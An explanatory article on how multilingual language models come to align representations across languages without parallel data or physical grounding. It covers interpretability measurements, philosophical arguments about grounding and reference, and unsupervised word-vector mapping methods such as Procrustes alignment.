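# How multilingual language models align languages without physical grounding

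## What does it mean for a model to align languages?

Cross-lingual alignment is the similarity between a language model's representations of words and sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. For example, a model trained on English, French and Finnish develops similar internal states for "dog", "chien" and "koira". Engineers care about alignment because training text is plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages, and they want what a model learns in one language to help it in others. Researchers care because nobody can yet fully explain where the similarity comes from.

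Leino and Tiedemann (2026) give a fairly clean example of alignment in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens of text, four fifths of it English and one fifth Finnish. One version got no parallel data, meaning texts paired with their translations, and English and Finnish documents never shared a training passage. They then gave this version 997 English sentences and their Finnish translations, and plotted its internal states in two dimensions. In the middle of the model, the English and Finnish points largely overlapped.

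Nobody gave this model a dictionary, and it has never perceived a dog. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and it is hard to see why predicting Finnish should require aligning it with English, since the model could in principle handle the two languages separately. Leino and Tiedemann concede that web text can still contain stray translations after passing a language filter, and a twentieth of the corpus came from the same collections of translated sentences that supplied the pairs for the other versions. The model may therefore have been trained on both halves of some translations, though far apart. Still, "few or no paired sentences" is a fair description of its training data.

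Alignment concerns how the words of one language match those of another. A model's lack of perception raises the separate question of grounding, or how words connect to the things they are about.

### What happens to a sentence inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (about 50,000 in the Helsinki model). Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

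The model works on numbers, so it starts by swapping each token for a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in this case. That vector is the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers, here 24. Each layer looks at the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, computes an update, and adds it to what was there. In a notation adapted from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, with h(i, j) for the vector at position i after layer j:

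h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value after a given layer is called a hidden state. A final step turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The embedding has to reflect the input token, and the last hidden state has to favour an output token, so both are tied to a particular language. The hidden states in the middle layers don't have to be tied to one.

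To compare two hidden states u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To compare whole sentences, researchers usually average the hidden states of each sentence's tokens first.

A raw similarity score can mislead because hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated sentences can score high. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports an average similarity of about 0.8 between English and other languages in the middle layers of Llama 2 and BLOOM, but that figure means little without the score for unrelated statements. Leino and Tiedemann compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones and found that the random scores rose and fell through the layers along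 with those of the real translations. The real translations still scored higher, but they also did so in an untrained model, possibly because names look the same in both languages.

A similarity score also cannot show whether the model uses the similarity. Activation patching tests this by running the model on two prompts, copying a hidden state from one run into the other, and checking how the output changes. Dumas and colleagues took one prompt asking for "book" in Italian and another asking for "lemon" in Chinese, and copied the hidden state at the last position from the first run into the second. Copying it at an early layer did not change the output. Copying it at layers 12 to 16 made the model produce the Italian for "lemon", and copying it at later layers produced the Italian for "book".

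### A shared subspace, a matching shape, the same direction

"The languages share a representation" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

The weakest claim is that two languages share a subspace, meaning that their hidden states vary along the same few directions out of thousands. A subspace is a flat slice of the full space, like a plane inside a room. A stronger claim is that the two sets of representations are alignable, meaning that a transformation such as a rotation can make one match the other. The strongest claim is that they are aligned, meaning that corresponding words point in similar directions without any transformation.

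In a simple example, the vectors for three English words and three Finnish words all lie in one plane. The English vectors stay fixed, and the Finnish ones come in three variants.

| Word pair | English | Finnish: same plane only | Finnish: alignable | Finnish: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / koira | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| cat / kissa | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
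| house / talo | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Cosine of each pair, top to bottom | | 0, −0.6, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |

In the "same plane only" column, the two languages share only the plane. "Dog" and "cat" are 37 degrees apart, while "koira" and "kissa" are 180 degrees apart. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so they can't align the two sets of words.

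The alignable column is easy to misread. Each Finnish vector is its English counterpart rotated by 90 degrees, so the two shapes are identical, but every matched pair has a cosine of exactly 0. The vector for "kissa" (cat) is also the same as the one for "house", so the model will treat "kissa" as "house" unless a later layer undoes the rotation. An outside observer can easily find the best rotation, known as the Procrustes rotation, but that does not help the model.

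In the aligned column, the Finnish vectors are 16 degrees from the English ones, and a layer that has learned to respond to "dog" will also respond to "koira".

Alignment in this last sense applies only within one model, because the directions of two separate models have no common meaning. Alignability can also apply between models. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found it between models each trained on a single language, using a fitted rotation and CKA (centered kernel alignment), a similarity score that rotation does not change.

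The weakest claim can hold in a trained model while the strongest fails. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a tiny model on arithmetic with 113 numbers, written in two invented languages with no tokens in common. When the training data held only addition, the two languages' answers occupied almost the same subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 on a scale where 1 is identical and random subspaces score 0.211. The model depended on those directions, since deleting one language's answer subspace wrecked the arithmetic of the other. Yet the average cosine between the vectors for the same number in the two languages was only 0.015. Decoding the answer to a sum in one language with the other language's number tokens gave the right result 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. A different mix of arithmetic tasks raised the cosine to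 0.843, but cross-language decoding was still right only 12.5% of the time. Similar directions are therefore not enough for one language's output vocabulary to reliably decode the other's hidden states.

The same care applies to real models, which are messier than this toy example. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied 88 languages in XLM-R, a multilingual model that fills in missing words. They subtracted each language's average hidden state and compared the subspaces that remained. In the upper-middle layers, the typical difference between two languages was no bigger than a five-degree rotation. The languages therefore vary along similar directions, but this result leaves open whether "dog" and "koira" have the same position along those directions.

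In the Helsinki model, the overlapping clouds of points are evidence for a shared subspace. Leino and Tiedemann's strongest result comes from a method that looks for the linear transformations under which the two languages correlate best. The correlation peaked at about 0.7, far above the score for shuffled pairs or for an untrained model, which supports alignability, though in a looser form than a rotation. Their evidence for alignment itself was the cosine scores, which they found unreliable, and a more behavioural test. Adding a fixed "Finnish" vector to the residual stream made the model continue English stories in Finnish. On a four-point scale where 1 means unrelated to the story, these continuations averaged 2.3, compared with 2.9 when the model was given the story in Finnish, so something about the story evidently carried over.

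Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) distinguish weak from strong alignment in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*. Under weak alignment, the nearest Finnish neighbour of "dog" is "koira". Strong alignment also requires "koira" to be nearer to "dog" than any other English word is. If the Finnish vectors in the table were 45 degrees away instead of 16, "koira" would still be the closest Finnish word to "dog", with a cosine of 0.71, but "cat" would be closer at 0.8, so "dog" and "koira" would be only weakly aligned. Hämmerl and colleagues doubt that a model could reach full strong alignment without losing useful information, since languages divide up meanings slightly differently.

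### Alignment is not transfer

Alignment is a property of a model's representations. It differs from cross-lingual transfer, a behaviour in which something the model learns in one language works in another without further training. The usual test for transfer is to fine-tune a model on labelled examples in English, say for sorting sentences by topic, and then run it on Finnish examples.

Alignment and transfer often go together. In the arithmetic model, a classifier trained in one language scored 49% in the other, about chance, when training covered only addition, and about 78% when the numbers were broadly aligned. In natural languages, *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) found that strong alignment correlates with transfer more closely than weak alignment does.

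A model can align two languages without transferring what it learns in one to the other. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained models on moves from the board game Othello, written in several invented languages. When two languages shared four tokens, a small classifier trained to predict the state of the board from the model's hidden states in one language could predict it in the other with 97% accuracy. Yet fine-tuning the model on better data in one language did not improve its play in the other.

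Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that extra alignment training helped a model on one task and hurt it on another. They trained XLM-R further to pull translations together, froze it, and then trained only a final classifying layer on English. With their full set of training objectives, accuracy across nine other languages rose by 10 to 13 points on sorting sentences by topic but fell by 1 to 4 points on labelling parts of speech. The frozen models were the same for both tasks, so how well a model aligns languages cannot by itself explain how well it performs in those other languages.

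Hämmerl and colleagues offer a reason why cosine similarity between languages is only loosely linked to transfer. A classifier can rely on a few directions in the hidden state that matter for the task and ignore the ones that mark the language. Transfer then needs the languages to agree only along those few directions, and a cosine over all 2,048 numbers may not reveal that agreement.

### The surprise of 2019

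The question arose historically from transfer. In 2018 Google released multilingual BERT, a single model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. BERT fills in hidden words from the context on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but the puzzle is the same. The model had one vocabulary for all languages and no marker for the language of the input, and nothing in its training rewarded it for treating translations alike.

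In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned the model to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the words correctly, even though the fine-tuning data contained no Devanagari. Fine-tuning on Hindi gave 97%. When fine-tuned on English, the model labelled 87% of words correctly in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese, and Pires and colleagues suspected that differences in word order were the cause. As a control, they tested the English-only BERT on finding names in text, and its scores dropped to near zero whenever the fine-tuning and test languages used different scripts.

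Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested the model on five tasks and 39 languages. One task was a three-way choice about whether one sentence follows from another. After training only on English examples, the model scored 82% in English and averaged 66% over 15 languages, with Swahili lowest at 50%. Wu and Dredze also asked whether the model learns one representation for all languages or a separate space for each, a question that much of the later work tries to answer.

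Pires and colleagues had a partial answer. They took 5,000 sentence pairs, computed the average difference between the English and German vectors, and added that difference to the vector of each English sentence. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German sentence was then the correct translation more than half the time. The two languages were therefore separated by a roughly constant offset. They guessed that the cause was word pieces that appear in every language, such as numbers and web addresses. Because these must have a single representation, they might pull the words around them into a common region, and then the neighbours of those words. Later writers call such shared items anchors. Wu's doctoral thesis, *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?* (2022), devotes one chapter to whether multilingual BERT learns cross-lingual representations and the next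 to how it does so.

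## Does a lack of contact with the physical world rule alignment out?

Many philosophers and linguists hold that nobody can learn what words mean from text alone. Even if they are right, a text-trained model may still be able to align "dog" with "koira". The obvious reason for treating the two words alike is that both refer to dogs, but the arguments are about grounding, and grounding and alignment can each exist without the other. The most general of the arguments does point to a different way alignment could fail.

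### The dictionary and the octopus

The usual starting point is a thought experiment in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Harnad, in which someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols the learner doesn't know. If Chinese is the learner's second language, Harnad thinks the task is difficult but perhaps possible, because codebreakers manage something similar with ancient languages and secret codes. He argues that they succeed only because they already have a first language and experience of the world. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, he thinks the task is impossible, and a footnote adds that having all of Chinese literature to read, which is close to a language model's position, would not help.

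Harnad's solution was to connect some words to the world through perception. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they saw one. The word "zebra" is then grounded through "horse" and "stripes". Only some words therefore need a direct connection to things, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies graph theory to the question of how many.

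As Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed the problem at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would help solve it, because they could learn to recognise horses. A language model is a neural network, but its inputs are tokens and it never perceives a horse, so a version of the problem applies to it too.

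In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions and communicative intents. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it is about something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A system that only learns to predict strings has no access to intents, so in their view it cannot learn the relation.

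In their best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns from the statistics alone to predict how one speaker replies to the other, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining human sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases the human, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for advice, and the octopus can't give any that is useful.

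Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus test now looks like a poor forecast of what such systems would be able to say. However, developers also train these chatbots on human ratings and often on images, so they are not the pure text predictors that Bender and Koller had in mind. The argument about what words refer to doesn't depend on the forecast.

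A less famous example from Bender and Koller isolates reference better. A model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which text goes with which photograph. It must then give the number of dogs jumping in a new picture. Bender and Koller call the test ridiculous because nothing in the training data connects the word "dogs" to any part of any picture.

### A theorem about hints in text

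One reply to Bender and Koller is that text contains hints about meaning. Programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value, and people write sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such hints could take an ideal learner. Their learner can question an oracle, which reports whether expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ:

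ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. The learner must produce a representation of each expression after finitely many questions. A second program without access to the oracle must then use two representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle reports a match, then represents the expression by the matching string's position in that order. "2+2" and "4" therefore get the same number.

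The learner fails on a family of small programs that test whether a number n is below a secret limit m, where m can be any whole number or infinity. Suppose m is infinite, so the test is always true. The learner queries finitely many values of n, the largest being, say, 1,000, and each time receives the answer that the test is equivalent to "True". A language with a limit of 1,001 would have given the same answers, but its test is false when n is 1,001. The learner therefore produces the same representations for both languages, so it must be wrong about one of them.

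The proof relies on strong assumptions: the learner must never make a mistake, n has no upper bound, and the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. If n were capped, the learner could find m in about log n questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for natural language, but say they have not proved one.

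Their theorem is also closer to alignment than to reference, because the learner has to work out only which expressions share a value, not what the value is. If English and Finnish were treated as a single language, the learner could ask the oracle whether "dog" and "koira" match, but that oracle would be a bilingual dictionary, which the Helsinki model lacked. So the positive result doesn't explain alignment, and the negative one would at most rule out perfect alignment.

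### Structure alone does not fix reference

A more general argument comes from Newman's *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the parts of the world they do not perceive. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances. The people and the dots share this structure but need have nothing else in common.

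Newman objected that any collection of the right size can have any structure. In the logic Russell used, a relation is just a list of which items go with which, and we can always write a list that produces the structure we want. Learning that the world has a certain structure under some unspecified relation therefore tells us only how many things it contains. The claim becomes informative when we specify the relation, and Newman concluded that people must know at least one such relation directly.

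Newman's objection seems very damaging for anything that learns only how words relate to each other, since those relations would fit any world of the right size. But *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the knowledge Russell described. If it is only the knowledge that suitable relations exist, then we know only how many things there are. If it picks out a particular structure, then we know something substantial about how things are related, though not which things they are. Matching two languages to each other would need only this second kind of knowledge.

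Putnam's *Realism and Reason* (1977) made a related point about language. If an ideal theory of the world is consistent, logic guarantees that it has a mathematical model with as many objects as the world has. If those objects are paired with things in the world in any way, and the words refer accordingly, every sentence of the theory comes out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001, revised 2025) gives a simpler version from Putnam's later work. If "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, with suitable adjustments for other possible situations, "A cat is on a mat" has the same truth value as before in every possible situation. Every other word can be reassigned in a similar way, and no amount of text could show which assignment was right. Adding a sentence about what causes people to say "cat" doesn't help, because "causes" can be reinterpreted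 too.

Putnam was arguing about human speakers, and for them the argument probably fails. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, and Michael Devitt replied that the right relation between a word and its object has to actually hold, and that it is not enough for a sentence describing that relation to come out true. People see cats, and the causal link between cats and the word "cat" exists whatever anyone writes about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consensus appears to favour the critics, though it is still open whether newer versions of the argument escape their objection. Putnam eventually rejected the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

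Those answers work less well for a language model than for a person. If human reference depends on causal contact with the world, someone has to show that a text-trained model has some too. Lewis also thought that some properties, such as being green, are more natural than artificial alternatives and therefore better candidates for what a word means. How natural a property is doesn't depend on who is talking about it, so this idea would help a model as much as a person.

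### Could a text-trained model refer to things after all?

In a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested in its philosophy chapter that scepticism about future models may be premature, because it found no definitive reason why they could never understand language.

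Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus test assumes meaning depends more heavily on reference than it does. They say much of meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as concepts that people do not get directly from perception either. On the conceptual role view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine whether it has meanings, and knowing that it trained on text is not enough.

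Bender and Koller anticipated something like this. They accept that a model might learn a kind of "deep syntax" from text, but think that calling it meaning leaves out what people use language for. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still makes Harnad's older argument that text is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols. Part of this dispute is about the word "meaning". An octopus that knew perfectly how "coconut" relates to "palm", "milk" and "catapult" might still be unable to pick out the coconut from a row of objects, and Piantadosi and Hill's argument doesn't require that it could.

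Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with what they refer to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. A model trained on the community's text may refer to things in much the same way. A sceptic can answer with a distinction from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it. The Finnish word "koira" refers to dogs whoever or whatever prints it, but that does not settle whether a model means anything by printing it.

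Anders Søgaard's *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) suggests a more direct answer to the problem of the unlabelled photographs. Programs can translate between two languages without a dictionary by matching the shapes that the two sets of word vectors form. If word vectors also form nearly the same shape as the physical world, or as human perceptions of it, similar methods might match words to things. As evidence, Søgaard cites studies in which a model's vectors for colour words resemble accounts of how people perceive colour, and its vectors for place names resemble a map, more closely in larger models.

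This avoids Newman's objection because it compares two specific relations, such as similarity between vectors and distance on a map, which might not have matched. But the researcher supplies the map, and, as with the Procrustes rotation, an outside observer's ability to find the match does not enable the model to use it. Colours and places are also favourable cases because they have an obvious geometry. How closely text and images match more generally is an empirical question.

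In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's worry, which is whether an internal state is really about something or only seems so to an interpreter. On their account, a state is about dogs if it carries information about dogs and has the function of doing so because training selected it for that. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but don't have that function, because nothing selected them for it. Text plausibly gives a model information about dogs, since dogs affect people, people write about them, and the writing shapes the model.

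The function is harder to acquire, because next-token training rewards a model for predicting false sentences as much as true ones. Mollo and Millière think later training on human ratings can supply it when the ratings reward factual accuracy. They also think next-token training may supply it on its own in limited domains, where keeping track of the world is a good way to predict the text. They do not think a camera or a body is necessary or sufficient.

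Bender and Koller could accept the part about ratings, since they allow that a system might learn meaning from text plus some further signal. The disagreement is about next-token training alone. Alignment does not require ratings, because the Helsinki model aligned English and Finnish without any.

### Matching words without matching the world

Alignment and reference are separate, however these disputes are settled. The table gives three ways of assigning things to the three English and three Finnish words in the aligned version of the earlier example.

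| Word pair | Ordinary reference | Both languages permuted | Only English permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog / koira | dogs / dogs | cats / cats | cats / dogs |
| cat / kissa | cats / cats | houses / houses | houses / cats |
| house / talo | houses / houses | dogs / dogs | dogs / houses |

When both languages are permuted so that "dog" and "koira" refer to cats, all the other words have to shift as well. "Bark" now applies to cats, so "dogs bark" keeps its truth value, as does every other sentence. The text therefore stays the same, and a model trained on it would learn the same vectors and pair "dog" with "koira" as before. The pairing is still correct, since both words refer to the same animals.

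The general case takes one line of algebra. Let r_E send each English word to what it refers to, and let r_F do the same for Finnish. Translating an English word means going from the word to the thing and back to the Finnish word for it, so the translation is t = r_F⁻¹ ∘ r_E. If a permutation π reshuffles the things for both languages, the new translation is

(π ∘ r_F)⁻¹ ∘ (π ∘ r_E) = r_F⁻¹ ∘ π⁻¹ ∘ π ∘ r_E = t

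and the permutation cancels out.

In the last column, the text and the vectors are again unchanged, and the cosine between "dog" and "koira" is still 0.96, but "dog" now refers to cats while "koira" refers to dogs, so the pairing is a mistranslation. We can't distinguish this case from the ordinary one using the vectors alone. We can rule it out only because English and Finnish speakers have both encountered dogs. Alignment therefore doesn't prove that two words refer to the same thing, let alone that the model has any grounding.

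It is just as easy to construct a model that is grounded but not aligned. In the earlier "alignable" column, every Finnish vector was at right angles to its English counterpart. Engineers could give such a model a camera, then train one component to match English vectors to the objects it sees and another to do the same for Finnish vectors. The vectors for "dog" and "koira" would both be matched to dogs, but their cosine would still be 0. In practice, training on the same pictures might bring the two languages' vectors closer together, but the definition of grounding doesn't require it.

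The sceptics allow for alignment without grounding. Harnad noted that if a machine performs well without grounding, as an automated dictionary might, there is no reason to demand that its symbols have intrinsic meaning. Bender and Koller wrote that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their thesis. But they suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. This is consistent with their definition of meaning as a relation, M, between expressions and intents, since a translation relates expressions to other expressions.

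Pairing words across languages can rest partly on statistics, and Harnad mentions word frequencies among the codebreaker's tools. He credits codebreakers' success to a grounded first language, but they need that grounding to learn what a text is about. Pairing an unknown word with a known one tells them this only if the known word already has a meaning. If somebody connected a model's English words to a camera, aligned Finnish words could inherit the connection, much as "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse", so alignment could pass grounding on without being a source of it.

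A text-trained model is also less cut off from the world than the octopus story suggests. People who had seen dogs wrote both the English and the Finnish text, and the habits of real dogs are presumably one reason "dog" and "koira" appear in similar contexts. The world may therefore help explain alignment even though the model never perceives it.

What alignment shows about meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, finding that "dog" and "koira" play the same role inside a model should count as evidence that the two words have the same meaning in the model. Someone who equates meaning with reference would take it as evidence only that the model pairs the two words.

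The permutation argument leaves alignment with one difficulty, which is that a language's words might themselves be reshuffled without changing the relations among them. Reshuffling the things that words refer to cannot disturb the match between two languages, but if the words can be reshuffled in this way, structure cannot determine which words correspond. Newman describes a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. There are 24 ways to pair its members with those of a second society of the same shape. Eight of them preserve every acquaintance, and nothing in the structure singles out one of the eight.

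The three words in the table can be matched by their angles alone. Of the English words, only "cat" is at 37 degrees to one of the others and 90 degrees to the other, and of the Finnish words, only "kissa" is. Only one of the six ways to pair the English words with the Finnish ones preserves all the angles. No argument about grounding can settle whether real languages are similar enough in shape, and asymmetric enough, for this to work across a whole vocabulary.

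## How can two languages be matched without a dictionary?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in word-vector models, which are much simpler than language models. A word-vector model gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and usually trains on a single language. When English and Finnish vectors are trained separately, they have no directions in common, so they can only be matched by the shapes that the two sets of vectors form.

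### From contexts to distances

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Dog" and "cat" both turn up near "vet" and "fur", while "house" turns up near "roof" and "rent". The skip-gram model turns this into geometry by learning to predict each word's neighbours. Every word has two vectors, v for when the model predicts from it and u for when the model predicts it as a neighbour. The model's probability of finding word i near word j is

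p(i | j) = exp(u_i · v_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_j)

Training raises the probability of the neighbours that occur in the text. Two words that occur with the same neighbours need similar v vectors to give similar predictions, so their vectors end up close together. The formula uses only dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. The orientation of the trained vectors is therefore arbitrary, but the distances between them carry information.

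Each language thus yields a table of distances. These two are invented.

| English | cat | dog | house | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| house | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| milk | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

| Finnish | kissa | koira | maito | talo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kissa | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| koira | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| maito | 6 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| talo | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

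Someone who knows no Finnish can still match the words by comparing the distances between them. Of the English words, "dog" and "cat" are closest to each other, and of the Finnish words, "koira" and "kissa" are, so the two pairs presumably correspond, though it isn't yet clear which animal is which. "House" is nearer on average to "dog" and "cat" than "milk" is, and "talo" is nearer on average to "koira" and "kissa" than "maito" is, so "talo" should mean "house". "House" is also nearer to "dog" than to "cat", and "talo" is nearer to "koira" than to "kissa", so "koira" should mean "dog".

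A computer can get the same answer by trying all 24 pairings and adding up how much the six matched distances differ in each. The correct pairing scores 3, and the next best, which swaps "dog" and "cat", scores 7. The tables don't have to be identical, but the mismatch between the languages has to be small compared with the differences between words.

Now suppose that in both languages the words for dog and cat are each at distance 5 from the word for house and 6 from the word for milk, and that the other distances agree exactly. Swapping the two animals leaves the table unchanged, so two of the 24 pairings fit perfectly and the distances can't show which is correct. Adding words resolves the ambiguity only if they break this symmetry. A fifth word such as "bark" could do so, because it would be nearer to "dog" in English and its translation would be nearer to "koira" in Finnish. But adding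 "meow" with the mirror image of those distances would restore the symmetry, since we could swap dog with cat and bark with meow at the same time.

### Laying one language over another

Attempts to match languages through patterns of co-occurrence go back at least to separate 1995 papers by Rapp and Fung. The approach became popular with *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), in which Mikolov, Le and Sutskever plotted the vectors for a few numbers and animals in English and Spanish, rotated the plots by hand, and saw similar arrangements. They then used the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations to fit a linear map from the English space to the Spanish one, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the nearest Spanish vector belonged to the listed translation 53% of the time, and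 one of the nearest five did 75% of the time. The abstract's figure of almost 90% for the nearest five covers only the half of the words with the highest confidence scores.

Mikolov and colleagues attributed the similarity to concepts "grounded in the real world", such as a cat being smaller than a dog. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that the people who wrote both texts had seen dogs. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, because it didn't compare words for physical things with other words.

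Later researchers got better results by allowing only rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance within a language. Finding the best one is the Procrustes problem. Let the columns of X be the English vectors and the columns of Y their Finnish translations, in the same order. The task is to find

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Because W doesn't change lengths, only one term depends on it:

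‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(Wᵀ Y Xᵀ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and we want this one to be as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection, so YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(VᵀWᵀU Σ). The matrix VᵀWᵀU is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when it is the identity. That gives

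W* = UVᵀ

The solution keeps the rotation in YXᵀ and removes the stretching. For the three word pairs in the "alignable" column of the earlier table, YXᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (2, 0), with stretching factors of 2 and 1. Setting both factors to 1 gives rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the 90-degree rotation that produced the Finnish vectors.

### Finding a first match

Procrustes needs word pairs to find the right rotation, but the easiest way to find word pairs is to apply that rotation and look for nearest neighbours. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) avoids this circularity by starting with adversarial training, which uses no word pairs. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish rotated English vectors from, for example, Italian ones, while the rotation is adjusted to make them indistinguishable. If the two clouds of vectors have the same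 irregular shape, the discriminator should fail only when one lies correctly over the other.

The result is rough, so the method then refines it. It pairs frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, treats these pairs as a dictionary, and solves the Procrustes problem for them. This raised English-to-Spanish accuracy from 75.7% to 81.7%.

Nearest neighbours are less reliable than they sound, because in hundreds of dimensions a few vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with a score called CSLS:

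CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, so a hub, which is close to many vectors, gets lower match scores.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, replaced the adversarial step with a method much closer to the distance tables above. The number of ways to pair 20,000 words has more than 77,000 digits, so they could not try every pairing. Instead, they sorted each word's row of similarities by size. In the first pair of tables, leaving out the zeros, the sorted row for "dog" is 2, 4, 7. The row for "koira" is 3, 4, 7 and the row for "kissa" is 3, 6, 6, so "koira" is the better match. We can see this without knowing any other word pairs.

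On real English and Italian vectors, this first dictionary was only 0.52% correct. The method then alternated between fitting a rotation to the current dictionary and building a new dictionary from the rotated vectors, randomly ignoring many candidate pairs in the early rounds to avoid getting stuck. Its accuracy reached 48.1%, slightly better than earlier methods that had started from 5,000 known pairs. A very weak starting dictionary was enough, but accuracy stayed near zero from a random start. Accuracy also fell to zero without the correction for hubs. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, found another starting point by matching the overall spread of the two clouds in each direction.

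These word matches soon became the basis for translating sentences. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) reports results between English and French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. The system scored 25 to 27 when it had either matched word vectors or an initial word-by-word translation, and about 9 when it had neither.

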